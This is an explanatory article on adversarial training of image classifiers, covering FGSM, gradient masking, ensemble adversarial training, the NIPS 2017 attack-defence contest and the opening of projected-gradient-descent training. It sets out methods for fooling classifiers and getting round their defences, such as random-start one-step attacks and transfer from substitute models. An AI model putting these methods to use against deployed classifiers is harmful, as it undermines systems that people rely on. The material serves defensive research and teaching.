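# Adversarial training of image classifiers against attackers with white-box access

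## Image classifiers, adversarial examples and what the attacker is assumed to know

Adversarial training is a method for making machine-learning models harder to fool. During training, the developer alters inputs to cause mistakes and trains the model to answer correctly on those inputs as well. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed list of classes. Much of it assumes a white-box attacker, who knows the model's architecture, its weights and any defence the developer has added. Both the attack and the training use the gradient of a loss function.

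### Scores, loss and two gradients

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A 28-by-28-pixel greyscale image has 784 numbers, and a 32-by-32-pixel colour image has 3,072, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. Image files commonly store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers in this field usually divide by 255 so that the values run from 0 to 1.

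The classifier computes one score per class from these numbers and picks the class with the highest score. The result depends on the weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network. *SoK* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016), a survey of security and privacy in machine learning, describes a model as a function of the input x and the parameters θ. Training adjusts θ. Once the model is in use, θ stays fixed and only x varies.

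The softmax function turns scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. In this example, the loss is 0.41 if the first class is correct and 2.41 if the third is.

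To train the network, a developer computes the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. These rates form the gradient with respect to the weights. The developer moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the step with other images. An attacker instead keeps the weights fixed and computes the rate at which the loss changes with each pixel value. This is the gradient with respect to the input, and a small step along it raises the loss on that image. Any software that can train a network can compute both gradients.

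Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write out the input gradient for cross-entropy. With z(i) for the score of class i, p(i) for its probability and y for the correct class, it is

∇ₓL = −(1 − p(y)) ∇ₓz(y) + Σ p(i) ∇ₓz(i),

where the sum runs over the wrong classes. A step along this gradient pushes the correct class's score down and the wrong classes' scores up, with most weight on the wrong classes that already look likely. The formula has a weak spot. When the model is almost certain of the correct class, 1 − p(y) and every p(i) in the sum are close to zero, and the gradient all but vanishes.

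The experiments repeatedly use three public collections of labelled images. MNIST contains greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 contains colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. ImageNet, in its usual form, contains more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) used standard undefended models for comparison, which reached 99.3% accuracy on MNIST, 95% on CIFAR-10 and 78.0% on ImageNet. Models also become harder to defend in that order, so a defence's success on MNIST is weak evidence that it will work on photographs.

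### The discovery of adversarial examples

Spammers were disguising messages to get past filters well before anyone worried about attacks on image classifiers, and the first general gradient attack came from that area of security research. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first published in 2013) considers classifiers that label inputs as legitimate or malicious using a function g(x), which is positive for malicious inputs. The attacker starts from a malicious input and follows the gradient of g downhill, staying within a distance d_max of the starting point.

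In a test on MNIST, the attack targeted a linear support vector machine, a simpler kind of classifier than a neural network, that had been trained to tell 3s from 7s. The attack altered a 3 until the classifier labeled it a 7, although to a human it only weakly resembled one. The more practical test concerned malware in PDF files. The classifier counted keywords, and the attacker could add keywords but not remove them. Five to ten additions nearly always got a malicious file past the linear classifier. An attacker without the trained model could train a substitute on 100 files labeled by the target classifier, and did only slightly worse.

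Neural networks looked much safer in this experiment because their g was nearly flat over large regions. The gradient there gave the attack no direction, so it stopped after a few steps. The attack worked far better when Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulled the input towards known legitimate files.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, brought the problem to deep image networks and coined the term "adversarial examples". For an image x and a chosen wrong class l, they looked for the smallest change r that makes the network classify x + r as l while every pixel value stays between 0 and 1. They could not solve this exactly, so they used L-BFGS, a standard optimiser, to minimise a weighted sum of the size of r and the network's loss for class l, and searched for the lowest weight on size that still gave the wrong answer. They report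 finding such a change, hard to see, for every sample on every network they studied. In their best-known figure, AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier, labels a whole column of slightly altered photographs "ostrich".

Random noise harms accuracy much less than adversarial changes do, even when the noise is far larger. On MNIST, adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to 0%, while Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 left it at 51%, even though the digits were hardly readable. The damage depends far more on the direction of the change than on its size, so testing a network with random noise will mostly miss this vulnerability.

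Szegedy and colleagues also found that adversarial examples computed on one network often fool another, even one with a different architecture or different training images. Examples made for a network with two hidden layers of 200 units caused an error rate of 20.3% on a network with layers of 100 units, while examples made for the smaller network caused an error rate of only 6.6% on the larger one. Somewhat larger noise caused no errors on either. Simple linear classifiers also failed on adversarial examples, so *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) objected to the common view that the flaw is specific to deep networks.

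Researchers proposed training on such inputs from the start. Biggio and colleagues suggested adding attack samples to the training set, though they expected this to cause more false alarms. Szegedy and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST with a pool of adversarial examples that they kept updating. Its test error fell below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% with ordinary regularisation. This error was measured on unmodified digits, so it doesn't show that the network resisted attacks.

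### The three parts of a threat model

How much adversarial examples matter depends on who might attack a model and what they could do to it. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that every proposed defence should come with a threat model, a statement of the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Without one, they say, a claim of robustness is often either impossible to refute or trivially false.

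An attacker may want any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong answer (a targeted attack). In malware detection, the attacker wants only to have malicious files classified as harmless. On ImageNet, untargeted success can be nearly meaningless, as when a classifier mistakes a German shepherd for a Doberman, so Athalye and colleagues ran targeted attacks there. They add that for a defender, withstanding untargeted attacks is the stronger claim, because the attacker has more ways to succeed.

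The attacker's changes must be limited, because a classifier should change its answer if a picture of a cat is replaced with a picture of a dog. Most work on images limits the distance between the original and altered pictures to a perturbation budget, ε. Under the ℓ∞ norm, this distance is the largest change to any single value. With ε = 8/255, which papers often write as 0.031, a pixel value of 100 on the 0-to-255 scale can become anything from 92 to 108. The attacker can change all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by up to that much at once, each up or down independently.

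The ℓ2 norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An attacker limited to an ℓ2 distance of 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale could change one value by half its range, or every value in a CIFAR-10 picture by about 2.3 steps out of 255. An ℓ∞ attacker who changes every value by the full 8/255 moves the picture an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74. A robustness figure therefore means little without both the norm and ε.

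Using either norm means assuming that a small change leaves the true class unchanged, and neither norm describes a real attacker very well. Carlini and colleagues concede that this threat model is "highly limited". They defend it by arguing that a classifier that fails against these small, well-defined changes will almost certainly fail against realistic ones, although one that withstands them may still fail against realistic ones.

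For the attacker's knowledge, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, give formal definitions. They treat training as a procedure that takes an architecture H, training images X with labels Y, and randomness r, and returns a model h:

h ← train(H, X, Y, r).

Their white-box attacker knows the training algorithm, the architecture, the data, the randomness and the finished weights. Their black-box attackers know only the training algorithm and the architecture, and can draw fresh images from the same source as the training data. A non-interactive black-box attacker cannot query the target model, so it uses a transfer attack. It trains a separate model, computes adversarial examples on it and hopes they also fool the target. An interactive black-box attacker can also submit any input to the target and see the predicted class. If the system also returns class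 scores, the attacker can estimate the input gradient by changing the input slightly and measuring how the scores change.

Even the non-interactive attacker in this scheme knows the training algorithm, and therefore which defence the developer used in training. Other writers define the terms differently. Papernot and colleagues count an attack as white-box when the attacker has some information about the model or its training data, even if it is incomplete. Grey-box is a looser term still; *Security-First AI* (2025) uses it for any attacker with limited or partial knowledge of the model. Because the labels overlap, a list of what the attacker has is more useful than a label. For example, one attacker in the work of Biggio and colleagues trained a stand-in model on 100 files. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), a survey of attacks on PDF malware detectors, treats attacks through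 a stand-in as grey-box, but under the definitions of Tramèr and colleagues, someone who knows the type of model and can query it is an interactive black-box attacker.

### Why assume that the attacker has the weights

Real attackers often lack the model's weights, so the white-box assumption needs justification. Part of the justification is Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from 1883 in cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. Cryptographers still keep a key secret, and Carlini and colleagues allow machine-learning defences a similar secret if the defender can replace it easily and an attacker who queries the system cannot extract it. Randomness drawn afresh for each input meets both conditions.

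Weights make a poor key by this standard. Replacing them means training a new model, and some of the old adversarial examples would probably still work against it, since adversarial examples carry over between separately trained networks. An attacker can also use queries to build a usable substitute for the model. Some people, including insiders, already have the weights. Papernot and colleagues rank insiders as strictly stronger than an outsider who can only watch network traffic.

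White-box testing also permits stronger attacks, which bring the measured robustness closer to the true value. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) attributes the popularity of white-box testing to this. A defence that survives a white-box attacker should also survive a black-box one, since the white-box attacker can always ignore the weights and attack as a black-box attacker would. Carlini and colleagues accordingly say that white-box robustness implies black-box robustness, but not the reverse.

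A defence that withstands the best possible white-box attack also withstands black-box attacks, because a white-box attacker can do anything a black-box attacker can. No tester can be sure of having run that best attack, however. *Security-First AI* warns that defences which are strong in a white-box setting may not carry over to a black-box one, which can be right about test results but is wrong about what attackers can do. A tester with full access usually follows the input gradient, and gradient masking makes that gradient misleading even though adversarial examples still exist. For instance, if a developer multiplies all of a model's scores by a large constant, every decision stays the same, but p(y) approaches 1 and the gradient vanishes. A transfer attack may then succeed where the gradient attack failed. Athalye and colleagues read such a result as a symptom of a white-box test that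 was too weak, which seems right.

### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a classifier gets right. A few hundred or a few thousand images are enough to estimate it. Robust accuracy is the share it gets right whatever the attacker does within the budget, and for most networks nobody can compute it exactly. With ε = 8/255, each value in a CIFAR-10 image can be any of up to 17 whole numbers, so the number of permitted versions of one image can have up to 3,780 digits.

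Researchers measure robust accuracy by running an attack and counting the images the model still classifies correctly. Suppose a classifier gets 950 of 1,000 clean images right and an attack finds adversarial examples for 400 of those. Clean accuracy is 95% and measured robust accuracy is 55%. Anyone can confirm the 400 failures by running the model on the altered images. A better attack might find adversarial examples among the other 550, so 55% is an upper bound on true robust accuracy.

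*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) defines a model's "obscurity" to an attack as the gap between its true risk and the risk measured with that attack. The gap can be very large. PixelDefend, a defence that tries to clean up a picture before classifying it, had 75% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255 under the original style of test, but less than 10% under the paper's stronger attack.

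A lower bound on robust accuracy requires proofs that no permitted change to a given image alters the classifier's answer. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) considers models that come with such proofs. The share of test images with a proof is a lower bound on robust accuracy, and the share still classified correctly under the attacks is an upper bound.

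## Training against the fast gradient sign method, 2014 to 2017

Generating each of the first adversarial examples for deep networks took a full run of an optimiser, so training on large numbers of them was impractical. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy of Google replaced the optimiser with a single gradient computation, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Adversarial training became practical on MNIST at once and on ImageNet two years later, and the trained models made far fewer errors on FGSM images. Researchers found in 2017 that much of this improvement came from the attack getting weaker rather than from the models getting harder to fool.

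### One step along the gradient

A classifier can tell 3s from 7s by computing one score, w·x + b, from the 784 pixel values x of an MNIST digit. An attacker who adds a change η to the image moves the score by w·η. If no pixel may change by more than ε, the attacker can move each pixel up or down by the full ε, choosing the direction that pushes the score toward the wrong class. The score then moves by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights.

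Let every weight be +0.02 or −0.02 and let ε be 0.25. Each pixel contributes only 0.25 × 0.02 = 0.005, but all 784 contributions have the same sign and add up to 3.92. A logistic classifier with a score of 2 gives its answer a probability of 88%. After the attack, the score is −1.92 and the probability is 13%. Random noise that moves every pixel by +0.25 or −0.25 is just as large, but its contributions mostly cancel, and the resulting shift has a standard deviation of only 0.005 × √784 = 0.14. The attack therefore moves the score 28 times as far as typical noise does. That factor is the square root of the number of inputs, so for a CIFAR-10 picture it would be about 55. (The example ignores the limits at 0 and 1, which stop some pixels from moving the full distance.)

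A neural network isn't linear, but for a small change η its loss is roughly

L(x + η) ≈ L(x) + η·∇ₓL(x).

The gradient now takes the place of w, and the same argument gives the change that raises this approximate loss the most. This is FGSM:

x′ = x + ε sign(∇ₓL(x)).

The fast gradient sign method needs one forward pass through the network to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues expected it to work because designers build networks from nearly linear parts to make them easier to train. At ε = 0.25 on MNIST, a simple softmax classifier misclassified 99.9% of the attacked images. A maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions, misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in those answers. A change of 0.25 per pixel is large, but MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, and people can still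 read the attacked digits.

The researchers also varied ε for one image and found that its class scores changed almost linearly, with wrong answers across wide, unbroken ranges of ε. In the linear account, adversarial examples fill a broad region on one side of the image, rather than the small "pockets" that Szegedy and colleagues had thought random sampling would seldom hit. This also helps to explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Networks trained for the same task learn similar weights, so changing an image in the same direction fools many of them. When a maxout network and a softmax classifier both misclassified an image made to fool the maxout network, they agreed on the wrong class 84.6% of the time. Averaging the outputs of twelve maxout networks still left an error rate of 91.1% when the attack targeted the whole group.

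Linearity can't be the whole explanation, though. If the loss were exactly linear within the budget, FGSM would be the best possible attack and taking more steps wouldn't help. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) reports error rates of 63% to 69% for FGSM on an undefended ImageNet classifier. An attack that took many small steps towards the class with the lowest predicted probability caused errors more than 99% of the time.

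### Adversarial training of a linear classifier

For logistic regression, FGSM finds the worst permitted change exactly, so adversarial training has a closed form. With labels y of +1 or −1, the ordinary loss is ζ(−y(w·x + b)), where ζ(z) = ln(1 + eᶻ). The attack lowers the margin, y(w·x + b), by ε‖w‖₁. Training on attacked inputs therefore minimises the average of

ζ(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b)).

(The formula printed in the 2014 paper also multiplies ε‖w‖₁ by y, which is correct only for y = +1.)

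This resembles L1 weight decay, a common way to keep weights small, which minimises ζ(−y(w·x + b)) + λ‖w‖₁. Weight decay adds the penalty outside ζ, whereas adversarial training puts it inside. With the weights from the example above, ε‖w‖₁ = 3.92. For an image with a margin of 2, the attack raises the loss from 0.13 to 2.06, so the image has a large effect on training. For an image with a margin of 10, the loss under attack is only 0.002, and the image has almost no effect. Weight decay with λ = 0.25 adds 3.92 to the loss in both cases. Adversarial training can therefore stop shrinking the weights once the classifier is confident enough, while weight decay always continues to shrink them.

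With more than two classes, L1 weight decay overestimates the damage from an attack even more, because it treats each class's score as if the attacker could perturb it independently, while a single change to the image usually can't do the most damage to every score at once. On MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues successfully trained maxout networks against attacks with ε = 0.25. An L1 coefficient of 0.0025 on the first layer, a hundred times smaller than ε, left the network stuck at more than 5% error on the training images, and smaller coefficients brought no benefit.

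A linear classifier can improve only a little under either method. Logistic regression misclassified 1.6% of clean 3s and 7s and 99% of FGSM images at ε = 0.25. Its score changes at the same rate everywhere, so it can't stay constant around each training image and still separate the classes. A network with a hidden layer can in principle represent a function that does both, but training isn't guaranteed to find it.

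### The first FGSM-trained networks

For deep networks, Goodfellow and colleagues averaged the loss on clean and attacked images:

L_mixed = αL(x) + (1 − α)L(x + ε sign(∇ₓL(x))).

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" (2014) mixes the loss on clean images and the loss on attacked images in equal parts (α = 0.5), a first guess that was never tuned. At each training step, the developer attacks a batch of images using the current weights, then updates the weights to lower the mixed loss. Because the weights change at each step, the developer has to compute the attack anew for each batch.

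The sign function's derivative is zero wherever it is defined, so the weight update treats the attacked images as fixed and can't account for how the attack will change with the new weights. The researchers tried smoother attacks that would let training account for this, such as adding a scaled gradient, but these improved clean accuracy less.

Adversarial training also improved accuracy on clean digits, reducing a maxout network's error rate from 0.94% to 0.84%. The researchers then enlarged the network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer and stopped training when the error on attacked validation images levelled off. The larger network's error rate averaged 0.782% over five runs, compared with 1.14% without adversarial training.

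The error rate on FGSM images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, but the network's average confidence in its wrong answers was still high, at 81.4%. Training on random noise of the same size barely helped. Noise of exactly +ε or −ε per pixel left the error rate on FGSM images at 86.2%, and noise drawn uniformly between −ε and +ε left it at 90.4%. As in the linear example, random noise seldom moves the score far, so most noisy images are no harder to classify than the originals.

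In their earlier attempt, Szegedy and colleagues improved accuracy only when they perturbed the outputs of each layer and kept a separate pool of examples for each. They found perturbing the higher layers more useful than perturbing the image. Goodfellow and colleagues found that perturbing layer outputs worked badly for units without an upper limit on their output, because training made the outputs so large that a perturbation of fixed size no longer mattered. Perturbing the image avoids this problem because pixel values have a fixed range, and it became the usual choice.

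These 2014 tests used only FGSM, the attack the network had trained on. FGSM images computed on the original, undefended network caused a 19.6% error rate on the trained network, slightly higher than the 17.9% from images computed on the trained network itself. This should have raised suspicion, because an attacker with the trained network's weights ought to do better than one without them.

### Fresh examples and stored ones

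It takes less computation to attack a finished classifier once, add the resulting images to the training set and train again. Thakur, Ding and Li (2020), in *Evaluating a Simple Retraining Strategy as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested this adversarial retraining on CIFAR-10 and on TinyImageNet, a reduced ImageNet with 200 classes and 64-by-64-pixel images. They then attacked the retrained classifiers.

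On CIFAR-10, the researchers retrained the network with 50,000 added images made with DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly approximates the classifier as linear and looks for the smallest change that crosses into another class. The retrained network correctly classified 90.13% of new test images made with DeepFool against the original network, nearly matching its accuracy on clean images. But when the researchers ran DeepFool on the retrained network, it succeeded 99% of the time, the same as before retraining. The success rate of the Carlini-Wagner attack, which runs an optimiser to find small changes, fell only from 100% to 99%. Retraining had changed the network's weights and therefore its gradients, but the attacker could still compute the new gradients.

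Both attacks search for the smallest change that works, with no fixed budget, so a success rate of 99% does not show whether retraining forced them to make larger changes. FGSM has a fixed budget, here ε = 0.07. Its success rate fell from 92.82% to between 44% and 48% on CIFAR-10, depending on how many stored images the researchers used, and from 98% to about 49% on TinyImageNet.

Thakur and colleagues conclude that retraining is an easy defence, because continuous access to a network's gradients is a strong assumption. Their evidence for attackers without such access comes from one attack, which adds the same pattern to every image. Its success rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 82% to as low as 13%. One attack is too little evidence to support the conclusion. An outsider can retrain a similar network and transfer examples from it, which the study didn't test. An insider needs only one copy of the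 final weights, not continuous access.

Regenerating the adversarial images at every step removes the weakness of a fixed set, because the network always trains against an attack on its current weights. But the attack can still become weak during training, and this became the main problem when researchers moved to larger images.

### Scaling up to ImageNet

Kurakin and colleagues trained Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier from Google, on 50 machines for about 150,000 steps. They replaced 16 of the 32 images in each batch with attacked versions and gave each attacked image 0.3 times the weight of a clean one. Attacked images had about 23% of the weight in the loss, compared with half in the MNIST experiments. Each batch had to contain both kinds of image because the network used batch normalisation, which rescales its internal values using averages over the batch. When the researchers trained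 with a single ε, the network became robust only at that ε, so they drew a random ε of up to 16/255 for each image.

Their preferred attack was a variant of FGSM that doesn't use the correct label. It takes one step towards the class that the model considers least likely, y_LL:

x′ = x − ε sign(∇ₓL(x, y_LL)).

Adversarial training on ImageNet raised accuracy on images attacked at 16/255 from 29.5% to 73.9%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 78.4% to 77.6%. A deeper version of the network, also adversarially trained, reached 78.1% on clean images and 74.4% on attacked ones. Unlike on MNIST, adversarial training slightly reduced clean accuracy. The researchers suggest that it limits overfitting, which helps when labelled images are few, whereas ImageNet networks of the time struggled to fit even their training images.

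Multi-step attacks undid nearly all of this. Kurakin and colleagues moved each pixel by 1/255 per step and cut off any change beyond ε, which at 16/255 meant 20 steps. When the steps led towards the least likely class, the adversarially trained network got 1.5% of images right and the undefended one 0.7%. When they led away from the correct class, the trained network did slightly worse than the undefended one, with 23.2% against 25.9%. Training on multi-step attacks was expensive and brought no robustness, and the researchers suspected that it needed much larger networks. (Projected gradient descent training succeeded on MNIST the following year.)

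Kurakin and colleagues also trained networks on nine kinds of one-step or random change to the images and tested most of the networks with FGSM. At a perturbation size of 16/255, accuracy was 36.7% with no adversarial training and 31.8% or 32.7% with training on random noise, depending on the kind of noise. Training on steps towards the least likely class gave 72.2%, and steps towards a random class gave 72.5%. Training on a version of FGSM that used the model's predicted class instead of the correct one gave only 40.0%. Their summary, that training on any of the one-step attacks is enough for robustness to all of them, overstates these results.

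### Label leaking

In the same comparison, a network trained and tested with ordinary FGSM was, oddly, more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones. It classified 88.7% of the attacked images correctly at 8/255, and 76.6% of the clean ones.

Kurakin and colleagues call this label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its step, so the pattern of raised and lowered pixels depends on that label. A single step is also predictable enough for a network to learn to infer the label from the pattern. The effect disappeared when the attack used the least likely class or took many steps. They also found it in the MNIST network of 2014, but only for 79 of 10,000 test digits at ε = 0.3, too few to hide the errors that the attack caused. They advise against testing with attacks that use the correct label and suggest using the model's own prediction instead.

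*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports label leaking even in networks whose training attacks never used the correct label, and treats it as a natural result of one-step adversarial training. For some small perturbation budgets, gradients that should have pointed in similar directions became slightly negatively correlated, and a step along the clean image's gradient lowered the loss. The paper suggests this as a possible cause of the leaking.

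*Gray-box Adversarial Training* (2018) nevertheless prefers FGSM with the correct label for training, because it was a stronger attack than the versions aimed at the least likely class or a random class. This held against both an ordinary network and networks trained on any of the three versions. Attack strength is a reasonable basis for choosing a training method, but FGSM is still an unreliable test because a network can pass it by recognising the attack.

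### How training can weaken the attack

Kurakin and colleagues argued that failure against multi-step attacks might not matter much if the attacker lacked the weights. Such an attacker has to rely on transfer, and multi-step examples transferred poorly. Between two copies of Inception v3 with different random starting weights, 56% of successful FGSM examples transferred, compared with 13% of successful examples made with many steps towards the least likely class. The attacker would therefore have to use one-step attacks, which the adversarially trained network seemed to resist.

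Tramèr and colleagues showed that a network trained with FGSM resisted FGSM images mainly when the attacker computed them on that same network. Training with FGSM lowers the loss on the images FGSM produces. The network can achieve this by becoming robust, so that no image within the budget has a high loss, or by bending the loss near each training image so that FGSM's step barely raises it. In the second case, images with a high loss still exist within the budget, but FGSM doesn't find them. Tramèr and colleagues call this a degenerate minimum, because the training loss is just as low as for a robust model. They compare it with reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its formal objective in a way that defeats the designer's purpose.

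A one-pixel example shows how this works. Suppose the attacker can change the pixel by any amount t between −1 and 1, and the loss is close to zero at the training image, t = 0. As t increases from 0, the loss dips slightly until t = 0.1 and then climbs to 3 at t = 1. As t decreases from 0, the loss rises only to 0.1 at t = −1. At t = 0 the loss increases in the negative direction, so FGSM jumps to t = −1 and reaches a loss of only 0.1. It misses the loss of 3 at t = 1 because of the small dip near t = 0.

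The researchers found this pattern in the Inception v3 network that Kurakin and colleagues had trained. They compared the loss after a one-step attack with the loss after a multi-step attack, which they used as an estimate of the maximum. The one-step attack reached 19% of that maximum on an ordinary Inception v3 and 7% on the adversarially trained network. The two attacks also moved the image in less similar directions on the trained network. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, fell from 0.13 to 0.02. With so many pixel values, two random directions have a similarity very close to 0, so 0.13 is higher than chance would produce.

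The adversarially trained network's gradient poorly indicated where the loss was high, even though it had not vanished. Its average length was 0.17, compared with 0.10 in the ordinary network.

The clearest evidence came from transfer attacks, which use examples computed on a different network. At ε = 16/256, the adversarially trained network misclassified 26.6% of one-step examples computed on itself and 36.3% of those computed on Inception v4, an ordinary network with a different architecture. An attacker who had never seen the weights therefore did better than one who used them for the standard one-step attack. The same was true for a second adversarially trained network, Inception ResNet v2, which misclassified 21.4% of its own examples and 31.0% of those from Inception v4.

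Learning to recognise FGSM images, as in label leaking, can't fully account for this, because adversarial training also weakened the attack itself. One-step examples computed on the adversarially trained Inception v3 were less effective even against networks not trained on adversarial examples. They caused an error rate of 31.1% on Inception v4, compared with 39.2% for examples from the ordinary Inception v3.

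This is a case of gradient masking. According to *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018), a masked gradient may be undefined, be zero almost everywhere, or point away from the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. Some defences mask gradients by design, but in adversarial training the masking is unintended and arises because it lowers the training loss.

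On MNIST, the severity of the problem depended on the architecture. After adversarial training, one convolutional network misclassified only 3.7% of FGSM images generated against it, but 29.3% of those transferred from another network. The problem was milder in a fully connected network, which stayed closer to linear. It was also milder in a network that randomly dropped some of its input pixels during training, probably because dropping pixels made the attacks more varied.

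### A random step before the gradient

If the misleading region is small, an attacker can step out of it before computing the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues first move every pixel by α up or down at random. They then take an ordinary gradient step with the rest of the budget:

x₁ = x + α · (random signs), x′ = x₁ + (ε − α) sign(∇ₓL(x₁)).

In the one-pixel example with α = 0.5, the random step lands at −0.5 or +0.5. At +0.5 the loss increases with t, so the second step reaches t = 1, where the loss is 3.

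This attack still computes only one gradient. On ImageNet, the researchers used the version aimed at the least likely class, with α = ε/2. Adding the random step raised the error rate of the adversarially trained Inception v3 from 26.6% to 64.8%. An attack with two gradient steps and no random start reached only 58.3%, so a random first step worked better than a first step along the gradient. The random step helped less against ordinary networks, raising the error rate of the ordinary Inception v3 from 69.6% to 80.0%.

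One possible remedy is to train on the random-start attack, which Tramèr and colleagues tried on MNIST for 100 passes through the training images. The network correctly classified more than 90% of random-start images but only 18.0% of images from a 20-step attack. Later work on one-step training found that accuracy against multi-step attacks can collapse suddenly, a failure known as catastrophic overfitting.

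### Ensemble adversarial training

A network can weaken an attack during training only if the attack depends on its own weights. Tramèr and colleagues therefore introduced ensemble adversarial training, which adds attacked images computed on other pretrained networks with fixed weights. For each batch, they picked a source at random, either the network in training or one of the fixed networks, and replaced half of the images with one-step examples from that source. A developer can compute the attacks on the fixed networks in advance, which reduces the computation for each batch, but Inception v3 needed 280 passes through the training data instead of 187.

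Tramèr and colleagues tested the trained networks with transfer attacks from three networks not used in training. They used 20 attacks in total, including one-step, random-start and multi-step attacks, and recorded the highest error rate. The table gives their results on ImageNet at ε = 16/256.

| Network and training | Error on clean images | Error, one-step white-box attack | Highest error, transfer attacks |
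|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3, one-step adversarial | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Inception v3, ensemble with two fixed networks | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Inception v3, ensemble with three fixed networks | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2, one-step adversarial | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
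| Inception ResNet v2, ensemble with two fixed networks | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

Transfer attacks became less effective, but clean accuracy was 0.4 to 2.2 percentage points lower than with one-step adversarial training. The third fixed network added little protection for Inception v3 and made the one-step white-box attack considerably more successful, so most of the benefit came from having any source of attacks that training couldn't influence. Gradient masking also declined, with the one-step attack on Inception v3 reaching 13% or 18% of the estimated maximum loss, up from 7%.

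This defense protects only against attackers who lack the model's weights. White-box attacks with a random start or many steps caused about as many errors as they did after ordinary one-step adversarial training. For the random-start attack on Inception v3, the error rate was roughly 65%. The fixed networks simulate an attacker who trains a substitute model and relies on its adversarial examples transferring to the target, but an attacker with the weights can attack the target directly.

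The protection is limited even against attackers without white-box access. Tramèr and colleagues prove a bound on the error under future transfer attacks, but it is useful only if those attacks resemble the ones used in training. They also didn't test attackers who query the model. If the model returns class probabilities, such an attacker could use them to estimate the gradient and run the random-start attack.

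### The NIPS 2017 competition

Google Brain organised a public contest between attacks and defences for NIPS 2017, a machine-learning conference. Teams submitted programs, and the organisers ran every attack against every defence on 5,000 unpublished images similar to those in ImageNet. They chose the budget at random from 4/255, 8/255, 12/255 and 16/255 for each group of 100 images. The final round had 91 untargeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defences. A defence's score was its average accuracy over all the attacks.

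The ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 came first among 70 submissions in the first trial round, with a score of 95.3%. Tramèr and colleagues then published its weights, so anyone could compute its exact gradients, although the contest was nominally black-box because attackers couldn't see the submitted defences. In the final round, the network served as the organisers' baseline. It scored 77.3%, which would have ranked 56th, and its accuracy against the most damaging single attack was 1.9%. Publication may not account for the whole drop, since attacks had also improved in general between the rounds. But the team that won both attack tracks had used the published network, along with seven others, to compute its untargeted attack.

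The winning attack adapted the multi-step method for transfer. At each step, it added the new gradient to a running total, which kept it from following the peculiarities of one network, and it attacked the averaged class scores of all eight networks. It fooled the defences 78.2% of the time on average, compared with 34.6% for the organisers' FGSM baseline. Kurakin and colleagues had based their hopes in 2016 on the poor transfer of multi-step attacks, but this weakness was specific to the attacks they had tried.

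The same team won the defence track with a network trained to remove adversarial changes from an image before classification. It averaged 95.3%, but one attack reduced it to 11.8%. The second-placed team resized and padded each image at random, then passed it to the published ensemble-trained network. It averaged 92.4%, with a minimum of 25.2%. The entry in 24th place had the highest minimum, 53.6%. It added random changes to the image and then used the same published network.

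A defence's minimum score is more informative about security than its average, because the average includes many weak attacks and a real attacker can choose the strongest. The minimum is still too favourable to the defence, because it assumes that the attacker uses the same program on every image. An attacker who tried every submitted program on each image and kept whichever worked would do at least as well, and probably better.

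## Training against projected gradient descent, from 2017

Networks trained with FGSM failed because a single gradient step could miss damaging changes within the budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues at MIT therefore trained on a stronger attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), they reported networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10 that kept much of their accuracy against white-box multi-step attacks, the kind that had defeated adversarial training on ImageNet. They also argued that a network that resists PGD should resist every attack that relies on gradients, but this argument has held up less well than their experimental results.

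### The min-max problem

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small. Mądry and colleagues let an attacker change each image first:

min over θ of ρ(θ), where ρ(θ) = E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

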